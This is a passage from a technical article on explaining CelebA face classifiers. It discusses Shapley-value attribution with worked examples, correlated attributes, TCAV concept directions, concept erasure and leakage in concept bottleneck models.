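| Attractive | 81.5% | 74.9% | 9.6% |
| Heavy Makeup | 92.3% | 88.9% | 6.4% |
| Male | 98.7% | 97.7% | 5.2% |
| Young | 88.3% | 82.0% | 8.8% |

The last column gives the deviation as a share of the distance between the classifier's highest and lowest scores.

On faces, the prior loss made little difference. Removing it lowered the explainer's average accuracy from 85.9 to 85.6 per cent, and the entropy of the contributions, which measures how widely the credit is spread, from 3.20 to 3.14. If the logarithms are natural, these entropies correspond to an even spread over about 25 and 23 attributes. The prior loss had a much larger effect in a separate experiment on animals, where the explainer divided the score among several hundred internal filters. For one network, it raised the entropy from 3.84 to 5.14, which on the same assumption corresponds to an even spread over about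 47 and 170 filters. Chen and colleagues also checked the contributions for animals, though not for faces, by switching off the filters for each part of a dog and recording the drop in the score. With the prior loss, the average error fell from 0.164 to 0.089.

### What the accuracy gap means

Chen and colleagues interpret the difference between the two models as the information the 39 attributes cannot express. That would explain why the difference is 6.6 points for Attractive and only 1.0 for Male. Much of what makes a photograph look attractive has no label in CelebA, while lipstick, beards and neckties together nearly determine Male.

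This interpretation is not quite right, because the gap depends on how well the explainer learned to set its weights as well as on what the attributes can express. As the Eyeglasses example shows, weights that vary freely with the image can reproduce any score from almost any attribute. The deviation between the two models' scores also measures imitation more directly than accuracy does, because accuracy compares each model with the labels and not with the other model. A classifier that is right on 81.5 per cent of faces and an explainer that is right on 74.9 per cent must disagree on at least 6.6 per cent, and could disagree on as many as 43.6 per cent if they make their mistakes on different faces.

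A model can closely imitate a classifier without using the same attributes. For 890 of the 1,000 invented faces, a model that uses only lipstick gives the same answer as a classifier that uses only sex. As an explanation of that classifier, the lipstick model would be 89 per cent accurate but would identify the wrong attribute every time. The 97.7 per cent for Male may likewise result more from the correlations in CelebA than from any similarity between the two models.

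Later work confirms that this is a practical problem. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that convert a network's activations into scores for named concepts and predict the target from those scores alone. When they replaced the concepts with meaningless random mixtures of the activations, accuracy remained competitive. With enough random mixtures, little information is lost, so the last part of the model can recover the original activations. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models, finding that a stand-in model can match another model's predictions without matching what those predictions depend on.

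In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the point on CelebA by blacking out the part of the face that shows an attribute, such as the glasses, and measuring how far the scores for Attractive and Male fell. They then compared the resulting ranking of 26 attributes with the weights of an imitating model of the kind that Schmalwasser and colleagues studied. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.14 and 0.29. Blacked-out patches look unnatural on a face, so the comparison is imperfect, but the patches alone are unlikely to explain agreement this low.

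### Shapley values and a worked case

Shapley values need no imitation. They are the game-theoretic rule for dividing a team's earnings, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each member receives the amount by which the earnings rise when he or she joins, averaged over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. For attributes, the "earnings" are the classifier's score. If N is the set of n attributes and v(S) is the score when only the attributes in S are present, the share of attribute i is

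φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the rise in the score when i joins S. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose that a classifier of Attractive gives a face the following scores:

- 0.40 with neither youth nor makeup
- 0.55 with youth only
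- 0.60 with makeup only
- 0.85 with both

The two attributes can be added in either order. If Young comes first, it adds 0.15 (from 0.40 to 0.55), and Heavy Makeup then adds 0.30. If Heavy Makeup comes first, it adds 0.20, and Young then adds 0.25. Each attribute's share is the average of its two contributions, which is 0.20 for Young and 0.25 for Heavy Makeup. The shares sum to the total rise of 0.45.

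No other rule satisfies four conditions at once. The shares must add up to the total, and an attribute that never changes the score must get nothing. Two attributes that always make the same difference must get equal shares. If two scores are added, each attribute's share of the sum must equal the sum of its separate shares. This uniqueness is the main argument for the method. It is a good argument but a limited one, because the conditions don't specify how to define v(S), which is what most of the disputes are about.

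The shares also conceal how the attributes combine. In the worked case, youth and makeup would add 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 if each had the effect that it has alone. The remaining 0.10 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. Other classifiers can combine the same attributes quite differently and produce the same shares:

| | Worked case | No interaction | Strong interaction |
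|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score with youth only | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score with makeup only | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Score with both | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Extra effect of having both | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Share of Young | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of Heavy Makeup | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last column, youth alone has no effect. With a threshold of 0.5, removing the makeup would change that classifier's prediction to "not attractive", while the other two would still predict "attractive". The shares alone are not enough to tell whether removing the makeup would change a classifier's prediction.

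An attribute's effects can cancel out. If the score is 0.50 with neither attribute, 0.60 with either one alone, and 0.50 with both, each attribute raises the score by 0.10 when added first and lowers it by 0.10 when added second. Both shares are therefore zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves more generally that a feature relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value.

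One remedy is to report the interactions too. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which add terms for pairs and larger groups of features. With two attributes, this gives the exact breakdown. The scores in the worked case are then 0.15 for youth, 0.20 for makeup and 0.10 for the combination, and those for the strongly interacting classifier are 0, 0.05 and 0.40. But the explanation quickly gets longer with more attributes, since 39 attributes form 741 pairs.

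### Taking an attribute out of a photograph

The formula requires scores for faces with some attributes absent. A player can stay at home, but a face cannot be without an age. The usual solution is to replace the absent attribute with somebody else's value and average over many people. For photographs, de Mijolla and colleagues did this with STGAN, an image editor trained to change chosen attributes of a face while leaving the rest alone. Their value function is

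v(S) = average over other pictures x′ of f(x, edited so that the attributes outside S take their values from x′)

If S contains only Male, for instance, the face keeps its apparent sex, while its age, hair colour and glasses come from a random person in the dataset. v({Male}) is the classifier's average score over many such edits. Computing every combination of 39 attributes would take about 550 billion averages, so de Mijolla and colleagues estimated each share from 5,000 random samples.

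Two people with the same labelled attributes still look different, so de Mijolla and colleagues added one more player, called "unlabelled". When it is absent, the method starts from another person's photograph and edits it to have the required hair colour, age, sex and so on. The unlabelled share includes everything the method cannot edit by name, from the shape of the face to the lighting. This share can be large, which shows that the named attributes do not fully explain a prediction. For one man classified as attractive, unlabelled factors received most of the credit.

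The classifier was a small network that predicted Attractive with 78.7 per cent accuracy. It depended more on sex than on any other labelled attribute, which De Mijolla and colleagues trace to the labels, where women are more than twice as likely as men to be marked attractive. Their global figure for each attribute is its average share of the probability that the classifier gives to the *correct* label, so the figures add up to the classifier's accuracy above what the class frequencies alone would give. A large value for sex thus means that sex helped the classifier reproduce the annotators' judgements. It does not directly measure how many points a change of sex would move a typical score.

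As a check, de Mijolla and colleagues explained a classifier with a different target, Mouth Slightly Open, and most of the credit went to the Mouth Slightly Open attribute, as it should. Another result is harder to interpret. For one man, editing the Young attribute hardly changed the picture visibly but moved the classifier's score considerably. De Mijolla and colleagues ran the classifier on a series of such edits and concluded that it really exploits this pattern. The runs show that the classifier reacts to the edited pictures, but not whether it reacts to signs of age or to some trace left by the editor. More runs on pictures from the same editor cannot settle that question.

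### Comparing two particular faces

Shapley values of this kind explain the difference between one face's score and an average over many faces, which does not correspond to any face one could look at. *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides up the difference in score between two specific pictures, an original and a counterfactual with five attributes changed. Attributes outside S keep their original values, so the method does not need to average over other people, and five attributes require only 32 pictures, one for each combination of changes.

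In one example, they made a generated face older, balder and more male, with less makeup and less blond hair. The score for Attractive fell from 0.73 to 0.12. Baldness accounted for 0.34 of the drop, age for 0.28, hair colour for 0.03 and makeup for 0.02. Making the face more male raised the score by 0.07, but in another pair the same kind of change lowered it by 0.05. A global figure for Male would average over these opposite effects.

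Readers can compare the two pictures to see what the numbers refer to. But the network that makes the changes learned them from a classifier trained on CelebA, and an edit towards baldness may also add other signs of age or masculinity. Lahiri and colleagues leave removing such spurious changes to future work, so for now the 0.34 is the share credited to everything the "bald" edit changed.

### Shapley values without an image editor

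Image editors are difficult to build for some kinds of picture. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs only an attribute predictor. (SHAP is a widely used family of techniques for computing Shapley values of a model's inputs.) The method mixes pixels from the face to be explained with pixels from a set of background photographs. It runs both the classifier and the attribute predictor on each mixture and lists the resulting attribute values and scores. When the Shapley calculation requires a score for a combination of attributes, such as an old woman with glasses, the method estimates it from the list instead of generating an image. The estimate is a weighted average of the listed scores, with the most weight on the entries whose attributes are most similar.

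Bitton and colleagues first tested this on simulated data with eight variables, where they could also compute the shares in the ordinary way. With 200 background examples, the two sets of shares had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means they are proportional. When they added a little noise to the attribute values, the similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. The effect of noise matters for CelebA, where attribute predictors make many mistakes.

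For a CelebA classifier of Attractive, no such answer was available, so Bitton and colleagues compared their global results with the correlations between the labels. Heavy Makeup had a positive influence and Male a negative one, matching the signs of the correlations. This is weak support, because a method that ignored the classifier and reported only the label correlations would have passed the same test. A list of real and mixed photographs will also contain few men with lipstick, so the method must estimate their scores from women with lipstick and men without, and will struggle to separate the effect of lipstick from that of sex. The results also depend on the number of background pictures. For one face, High Cheekbones was the seventh most important attribute with 50 pictures but was not in the top nine with 150.

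### Explaining the nearest boundary instead of the score

People may care less about what produced a score than about what would change the decision. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) give the example of a mortgage applicant who has been refused. The applicant wants to know what would have changed the bank's answer and doesn't care about small changes in the estimated risk of default. Their method looks for the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to the other, and describes the part closest to the face in question.

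The method works in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each photograph into a short list of numbers and can reconstruct the photograph from them. It takes the nearest training pictures that the classifier puts in the opposite class. It then finds the point where the prediction changes on the line between the original face and each of these pictures, by repeatedly halving the interval. It keeps the point closest to the original face and generates new faces around it by varying the attributes. The classifier labels these faces, and the method fits a linear model to predict the labels from the attributes. The coefficients show which mixture of attribute changes would reverse the prediction with the smallest overall change.

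Vlassopoulos and colleagues used nine attributes and 30 test pictures to explain a CelebA classifier that separated smiling women from everyone else. The linear model agreed with the classifier on 97.3 per cent of the generated faces. Guessing would have agreed on roughly 50 per cent, because about half of those faces lay on each side of the boundary.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues also adapted LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to a classifier's scores around the original input, and reported a fidelity of 32.7 per cent for it. This figure is not directly comparable with the linear model's 97.3 per cent, which is the share of faces that the model puts on the correct side of the boundary. LIME's figure is an R², the share of the variation in the classifier's probabilities that its model accounts for. A model could put every face on the correct side and still get the probabilities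 badly wrong. The two methods also generate their test faces in different places, as the researchers point out. When they measured how far one must move in the recommended direction to reverse the prediction, the distances for the two methods were nearly equal, at 2.0 and 2.1 units of latent space.

A high fidelity score also depends on where one measures it. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a simple model imitated its target markedly less well near the input being explained than across the whole neighbourhood. The overall score was higher because most of the test samples lay farther from the input, where imitation was easier.

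Male and Smiling were important in the explanations, as they should be for a classifier of smiling women. So were Mouth Slightly Open and Blurry, which Vlassopoulos and colleagues regard as improper influences. Blurriness shows an advantage of attributes over heat maps, since no particular region of the picture contains it. They also warn that if all the men in a dataset have short hair and all the women have long hair, the attribute direction for Male will also stand for hair length, and its coefficient will reflect both.

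### Correlated attributes and impossible faces

All these methods share a problem that better software cannot fix. When attributes are correlated, the data do not determine how to divide the credit between them, and the usual way of dividing it relies on the classifier's predictions for faces that do not exist.

In the invented group of 1,000, 400 of the 500 women and 10 of the 500 men wear lipstick. The classifier that uses only lipstick gives a woman with lipstick a score of 1. The average score across the group is 0.41, which leaves 0.59 to divide between sex and lipstick.

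*Interventional* Shapley values draw the value of an absent attribute from the whole group. If only the woman's sex is present, the chance of lipstick is still 0.41, so knowing her sex adds nothing to the expected score. *Conditional* Shapley values draw the absent value from people who share the attributes that are present. Since 80 per cent of the women wear lipstick, learning that she is a woman raises the expected score from 0.41 to 0.80. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes *asymmetric* Shapley values as giving no weight to orders in which an effect comes before its cause. If sex influences who wears lipstick, only the order with sex first counts.

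| Version | Share of sex | Share of lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.59 |
| Conditional | 0.195 | 0.395 |
| Asymmetric, with sex before lipstick | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The classifier, the face and the total are the same in every row. Researchers disagree about which version to use, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes their positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and they recommend the interventional one for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one relies on combinations that never occur in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi counted at least four definitions of a Shapley value for models, which give different results even in simple cases.

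The interventional version is the right one here for showing what the classifier responds to, because sex has no effect on this classifier and only that version gives sex a share of zero. However, the calculation treats men with lipstick as 20.5 per cent of all faces, when they are 1 per cent of the group. This is harmless with a rule as simple as "lipstick or no lipstick", but a real network is trained on hardly any such faces, and its scores for them may be erratic. Some combinations of CelebA attributes are also contradictory, such as No Beard with Goatee or Bald with Bangs, and an image editor asked for one of these will draw something that fits neither description.

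*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a similar contradiction in a loan decision. Applicants can fail a credit check only if their credit is bad, but plain SHAP also averages over applicants with good credit and a failed check. With three features, plain SHAP gives credit a share of 0.176 and gender a share of 0.097, whereas the paper's criterion for a correct ranking places gender above credit.

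One solution is to use only attribute combinations that the data support. Frye and colleagues proposed "on-manifold" Shapley values for this purpose, but *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* defines these as filling in the absent features according to the ones that are present. They are therefore conditional, and again give sex a share of the score. Another solution is to specify a model of how the attributes influence one another and compute causal Shapley values from it. The results then depend on how accurate the model is, and CelebA's labels do not provide such a model.

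A prediction score is also hard to divide between two attributes that are nearly interchangeable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and extends the result to conditional Shapley values for features with equal causal effects. In its simulations, two features with slightly different effects still often swapped ranks, at rates of 0.479 for marginal SHAP and 0.337 for interventional SHAP, as computed by a common software package. Wearing Lipstick and Heavy Makeup have a correlation of 0.80 in CelebA, so an explanation that ranks one above the other deserves little trust. Treating the two as one attribute with a joint share would be safer.

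*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) goes further, arguing that the game-theoretic question does not match what people want from an explanation. It advises against the method except in narrow settings where the values have a clear meaning. How clear people find a version also does not show whether it is correct. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts rated clearest treats all absent features as independent of one another, which produces even more impossible combinations than the interventional version.

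### Shapley values over concepts inside the network

Shapley values can also divide credit among concepts represented inside a network, with no need to edit the photograph. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the usual starting point, and research in 2025 and 2026 has largely been about whether its results can be trusted. Its players are concept directions, and the quantity it divides is how much of the network's accuracy one can recover from those concepts:

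completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If a network is right 90 per cent of the time, the concepts alone give 80 per cent and guessing gives 50 per cent, completeness is 0.75. A concept's share is its average contribution to this figure over all combinations of the other concepts. Because the share measures a contribution to performance over a dataset, it does not explain what moved the score of a particular face. For this reason, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, tests ConceptSHAP only as a global explanation, combining it with concept directions learned from labelled examples.

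*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) criticizes how ConceptSHAP's designers evaluated it. Their evaluation measures the accuracy recoverable from the concepts by training a small extra network to convert concept scores back into activations. That network can do a lot of computation that the reader of the explanation never sees. The evaluation also ignores the shares themselves, so assigning them at random would not change the result. Kumar and Ahuja propose a stricter test that multiplies each concept's strength by its stated importance, adds up the products and compares the sum with the classifier's output for every class. As they replaced the concepts with random ones, measured faithfulness fell under their test but not under the earlier ones. Their test also showed that several methods with convincing pictures were unfaithful.

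*CE-FAM* (2025) compares its concept contributions with those of a method that approximates Shapley values. The comparison is by eye and covers a single photograph, because the true contributions are unknown. Tokas and colleagues hide one concept at a time and report the change in the score, instead of dividing a total among concepts. This makes the result easier to check against the classifier. However, the changes need not add up to any particular total, and the method cannot handle concepts that cannot be masked, such as lighting or happiness.

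## Finding attributes inside a network, or building a network around them

ConceptSHAP and its successors divide credit among concept directions that have to be found first. Researchers usually find them by comparing photographs that have an attribute with photographs that lack it, so a direction meant for lipstick can partly represent being a woman. Another option is to build a network that predicts named attributes first and then predicts the target only from them. This avoids the search, but the attribute scores may contain more information than the trait they are named after, or may represent something else entirely.

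### TCAV step by step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, in 2018. To find out whether a classifier of Attractive responds to lipstick, one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network. Run photographs with and without lipstick through the network and record that layer's activations a, a list of numbers for each photograph.
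2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It finds a flat boundary between them, and the vector v perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the lipstick side, is the concept direction.
3. Take a photograph x from the target class and compute how fast the target score h would rise if its activations moved slightly along v. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.
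4. Do the same for every photograph in the class. The TCAV score is the share for which S(x) is positive.

The direction depends on which photographs are used to compute it, so researchers repeat the procedure with different samples and test whether the scores differ reliably from chance. *E-TCAV* used 30 repetitions.

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a tiny step towards lipstick would raise the target score for 90 per cent of the photographs, but it doesn't measure the size of the increase. Suppose one classifier's score rises at a rate of 0.01 for each of 100 photographs, which gives a TCAV score of 1.0 for lipstick. A second classifier's score rises at a rate of 3 for 60 photographs and falls at a rate of 0.01 for the other 40. Its TCAV score is only 0.6, although its average response to lipstick is about 180 times as large.

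The TCAV score loses the most information near the end of the network. If only linear steps lie between the chosen layer and the classifier's score, then h(a) = w · a + b, and the derivative is w · v for every photograph. The TCAV score must therefore be either 1 or 0, and a w · v of 0.0001 gives the same 1 as a w · v of 10. *E-TCAV* proves this and replaces the separate calculation for each photograph with a single product of two vectors, which cut the running time on CelebA by between 12 and 32 per cent. Repeating the test at this layer can show that the sign is stable, but the effect may still be negligible.

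### The necktie test

*E-TCAV* tested the method on three networks trained to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, with Wearing Necktie as the explanatory attribute. The original method's linear classifier is a support vector machine, which places the boundary according to the examples closest to it. With this classifier, the necktie's score for the class "not blond" was 1.000 at the last layer before the output in all three networks. One layer earlier, it was 0.967, 0.533 and 0.452. The 0.533 has a standard deviation of 0.507 over the 30 repetitions, which is what sixteen scores of one and fourteen of zero would give. Whether that network seemed to associate neckties with "not blond" depended on which photographs were used to compute the direction.

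*E-TCAV* recommends a simpler direction, the average activation of the photographs with the attribute minus the average of those without. This direction depends less on a few unusual examples, and with it every necktie score was 1.000 at every layer tested. *E-TCAV* also proposes using the last layer as a stand-in for the few layers before it, because their scores mostly agree. Agreement, measured as 1 minus the average difference between the scores, was usually above 0.75, but for one network on CelebA it was 0.200 between the last layer and the one just before it.

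Stable scores can still come from the wrong direction. As evidence that the direction is right, *E-TCAV* relies on a known association in CelebA, where 99.35 per cent of people with blond hair wear no necktie. The link is weaker than this figure suggests, because by CelebA's labels about 93 per cent of all images show no necktie. Knowing that someone wears no necktie raises the chance of blond hair only from about 15 to about 16 per cent. The presence of a necktie is more informative, as it lowers the chance to about 1 per cent, but only about 7 per cent of images show one, and "not blond" was already the likely answer for them.

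Sex is the confounder behind most of the remaining difference, and neckties are one sign of it. Men make up about 42 per cent of CelebA's images but only about 6 per cent of the blond ones. If blond men wore neckties as often as other men, about 1 per cent of blond people would wear one, close to the actual 0.65 per cent. A direction that represented being male and had nothing to do with neckties could have passed the same test, because moving along it would raise the "not blond" score of a network that associates being male with not being blond.

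### A lipstick direction that contains sex

The invented group of 1,000 faces shows how this mixing happens. Suppose that a layer has just two activations. One is 1 for lipstick and 0 for none, and the other is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Of the 410 people with lipstick, 400 are women, so their average activations are (1, 0.976). Of the 590 without, 100 are women, which gives (0, 0.169). The difference between the averages is

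v = (1, 0.806)

and this "lipstick" direction contains nearly as much sex as lipstick. For a classifier that responds only to sex, the score rises along v at a rate of 0.806 for every face. Lipstick gets a perfect TCAV score of 1, although adding or removing it would never change the prediction.

A support vector machine would do better here, because the lipstick activation alone separates the two sets perfectly. Real networks rarely contain such a clean activation. If lipstick is hard to detect in some photographs, a separator can make fewer errors by also using sex. TCAV has no step that would reveal this, since a direction may separate the examples accurately partly by using something that usually accompanies the attribute.

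The remedy is to choose the photographs so that women make up the same share of both sets, which makes the sex part of v zero in the example. This requires women without lipstick and men with it, who are scarce in CelebA. Balancing is practically impossible for Mustache because the training set has about three women with that label. *E-TCAV* drew its examples at random from those with and without each attribute and did not balance them by sex. One of its CelebA tasks was to explain classifiers of Male by Bald, Mustache, Wearing Lipstick and Wearing Necktie. A strong score for lipstick in that task may show only that the classifier responds to sex, which it was trained to detect.

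Random label errors matter less than systematic ones. If the mislabelled faces otherwise resemble faces with the same true attribute value, the errors multiply the difference between the averages by 1 − e₁ − e₀, which shortens it without changing its direction. For Wearing Necktie, that factor is 0.69. TCAV counts only signs, so the score stays the same. Systematic errors, such as those in Mouth Slightly Open, turn the direction towards whatever they correlate with.

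### Erasing an attribute

TCAV estimates what would happen after a tiny step. A stronger test removes the attribute from the activations altogether and runs the rest of the network on what remains. If a classifier of Attractive does much worse once lipstick has gone, it was using lipstick or something that disappeared along with it. In the simplest version, one scales v to length 1 and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

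a′ = a − (a · v) v

At the last layer, this changes the score by −(a · v)(w · v). The change has a size as well as a sign, and it varies between photographs.

Erasure does not solve the problem of a mixed direction. In the two-activation example, a woman with lipstick has activations (1, 1). Removing the "lipstick" direction (1, 0.806) leaves about (−0.09, 0.12). The classifier that responds only to sex then gives her 0.12 instead of 1, so the test would wrongly indicate that it depends heavily on lipstick. An erasure test therefore needs to check both that the attribute is gone and that the other attributes remain.

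Avitan and colleagues designed MANCE with both checks in mind. Subtracting one direction often leaves enough information for a non-linear network to recover the attribute. Subtracting many directions can produce activations unlike those of any real photograph, which damages the other information they carry. Avitan and colleagues assume that the activations of real photographs lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that an edit that stays on this surface will do less damage.

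Each round of MANCE starts with a probe, a small network that predicts the unwanted attribute from the activations. The probe's gradient gives the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. For each photograph, MANCE finds the most similar unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to the ones with more variation, and subtracts the activations' component along the result. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight, since removing the most obvious trace of an attribute can expose another. The full version begins with two simpler operations, which remove the difference in averages between faces with and without the attribute, and then the two directions in which the spread of the two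 groups differs most.

### What erasure removed from CelebA

Avitan and colleagues erased each of the forty attributes in turn from the output of CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and their captions. They then trained a new probe to detect the erased attribute and measured how much more accurate it was than always giving the more common answer. As controls, they checked whether five other attributes were still readable, first the five least correlated with the erased one and then the five most correlated. The table shows the new probe's remaining advantage, in percentage points, when the controls could lose at most 3 or 5 points of accuracy on average.

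| Erased attribute | Least correlated controls, loss up to 3 | Most correlated controls, loss up to 3 | Most correlated controls, loss up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Young | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attractive | −0.3 | limit exceeded | 15.3 |
| Heavy Makeup | 0.0 | limit exceeded | 13.0 |
| Wearing Lipstick | −0.3 | 35.0 | 28.7 |
| Male | 0.0 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Smiling | 0.0 | limit exceeded | limit exceeded |

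With the least correlated controls and the 3-point limit, MANCE stayed within the limit for all 40 attributes and brought 39 of them to within half a point of guessing. With the most correlated controls, it stayed within the limit for 34 and brought 28 down to guessing. Obliviator, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, stayed within the same limit for 15. A version of MANCE that took steps of similar size without keeping to the manifold did so for 20, which supports the idea that keeping to the manifold helps.

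The controls most correlated with Male include lipstick. Even a better algorithm could not have removed sex while leaving lipstick readable, because in the invented group lipstick alone is enough to guess a person's sex correctly 89 per cent of the time. When the controls were attributes almost unrelated to sex, such as Narrow Eyes and Blurry, the method could remove Male completely, but the test no longer showed whether it had also removed lipstick.

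The success with rare attributes is weaker evidence than it seems. Avitan and colleagues used 1,200 training images and 300 test images for each attribute, so only about 27 training faces would be labelled bald. A probe trained on so few examples may do no better than always answering "not bald", even before erasure. For Bald, Mustache and several other rare attributes, the probe also detected nothing after erasure with the simplest method in the comparison.

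These figures describe what a new probe can recover from CLIP. They do not show what a face classifier uses, because a network can contain information about eyeglasses that never affects its prediction of attractiveness. To test what the classifier uses, one would have to pass the edited activations through its remaining layers and compare the scores before and after the edit. MANCE makes this possible because its output has the same length as the original activations, which Obliviator does not guarantee. Even then, the result for Male would be hard to interpret, because the edit would either leave most of the information about sex in place or also damage the traits that go with it.

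### Predicting the attributes first

The methods described so far look for attributes inside a trained classifier. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces that classifier with one built around the attributes. One part of the network predicts the explanatory attributes from the photograph, and the other predicts the target from those attribute scores only. The second part is often just a weighted sum, in which case each attribute's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight, and the explanation doesn't have to be reconstructed afterwards.

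Suppose that a bottleneck for Attractive computes

f = 2 × Young + 1.5 × Wearing Lipstick − 2

For one woman, the model gives Young a score of 0.2 and Wearing Lipstick a score of 0.9. Then f is −0.25, the probability is 0.44, and the prediction is "not attractive". A user who can see that the woman is young may change the score for Young to 1, which raises f to 1.35 and the probability to 0.79. The main practical attraction of bottlenecks is that users can make such corrections. A correction also shows how the final step responds when one attribute score changes and the others stay the same.

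The correction changes only that one prediction, not the attribute predictor, so the next similar face may get the same wrong score. If a user corrects Male, the scores for No Beard and Wearing Lipstick also stay the same, even if the same error affected them. Some newer bottlenecks model how attributes depend on one another, so that correcting one also adjusts others.

### Leakage

The final step receives scores such as 0.90 or 0.99, which can carry more information than a plain "yes". Suppose that a bottleneck gives Wearing Lipstick a score of 0.90 for older women with lipstick and 0.99 for younger ones. Both scores are correct at a threshold of 0.5, so the attribute predictor makes no mistakes. If the final step computes f = 50 × Wearing Lipstick − 47, it gives −2 for the older women and 2.5 for the younger ones. The difference in output comes from age, but the explanation attributes it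 to lipstick. This is **leakage**, in which attribute scores carry information that is not part of the attribute.

Leakage also makes user corrections unreliable. If a user sees lipstick on an older woman and replaces 0.90 with 1, f rises to 3 and the prediction reverses, even though the original value already correctly indicated lipstick.

Training both parts together encourages leakage, because the attribute predictor can improve the target prediction by encoding extra information in its scores. In a sequential bottleneck, developers train the attribute predictor first, freeze it, and then train the final step. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two arrangements on photographs of birds. With sixteen attributes, the sequential model identified the species with 72.1 per cent accuracy, and the jointly trained model with 63.2 per cent. The paper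 concludes that its results do not depend on leakage and calls the sequential arrangement free of it. This slightly overstates the case. Sequential training no longer rewards the predictor for encoding extra information, but a lipstick score learned only from lipstick labels can still vary with age or lighting, and the final step can learn to use that variation.

In another bird experiment, Chen and colleagues corrected sixteen of 112 attributes. A final step trained on just those sixteen was right 88.7 per cent of the time, but one that combined the sixteen corrected values with 96 predicted scores was right only 83.0 per cent of the time. They think accuracy fell because the mixture of definite answers and graded scores differs from what that final step was trained on.

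### Reading an attribute from the right part of the face

An attribute score can also be accurate for the wrong reason. A bottleneck might recognise lipstick from eye makeup, since the two often appear together, and training on the labels alone would not correct this. To prevent it, the Evidence-Aligned model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* uses extra training data, which for faces consists of masks marking the lips, hair, glasses and other parts in each picture.

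The model divides the photograph into a 16 by 16 grid and computes, for each attribute, how strongly each cell supports it. The attribute score is the average of these values, so a map of them shows where the score came from. Training adds three requirements. The features inside the region marked by a mask must match their own attribute better than any other. Support must be high inside the region and low outside it. Blurring the region must lower the score more than blurring another part of similar size. The model needs the masks only during training.

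All 38 explanatory attributes in the CelebA test had a region except Bald, Blurry and Young. The target was a combination of eight attributes, with 96 versions common enough to include. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* checked location by placing a 90 by 90 pixel window around the brightest point of each attribute's heat map and counting a hit if the window touched the correct region. The table compares the model with a version trained without the three requirements and with two other bottlenecks. Average precision is high when faces with an attribute get higher scores than faces without it.

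| Model | Correct combination | Average precision for attributes | Location hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-Aligned | 40.9% | 73.2% | 99.9% |
| Same model without region training | 40.9% | 73.4% | 64.8% |
| CEM, trained on attribute labels | 38.5% | 72.9% | 86.8% |
| LF-CBM, trained without attribute labels | 33.6% | 40.0% | 91.3% |

The accuracy of 40.9 per cent counts only cases where all eight attributes are right at once, so it is compatible with high accuracy on each attribute. If each were right 89 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be right about 39 per cent of the time.

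The first two rows show that without region training, location hits fell by 35 points, while attribute and target accuracy hardly changed. Anyone who checked only attribute accuracy would therefore miss the difference between the two models. Masks for just 5 per cent of the training pictures were enough to beat the best competing model on location by 8.5 points.

The location test is lenient, particularly on faces, because the window covers 16 per cent of the 224 by 224 pixel picture and facial features are close together. LF-CBM had the second-highest hit rate although it was the worst of the four at predicting the attributes. A sequential bottleneck's map for lipstick peaked on the chin and still counted as a hit. The models differ more clearly on regions smaller than 1 per cent of the picture, where the Evidence-Aligned model scored 99.8 per cent, the sequential bottleneck 59.9 per cent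 and CEM 57.8 per cent.

An attribute score can come from the right part of the face and still measure the wrong trait. A lipstick score that comes entirely from the lips might depend on their colour, or on a shape more common among women. Similarly, a High Cheekbones score may come from the cheeks and still depend on whether a smile has lifted them. Training a network to use the right region can stop it from inferring lipstick from the eyes, but it cannot separate two traits that appear in the same place.

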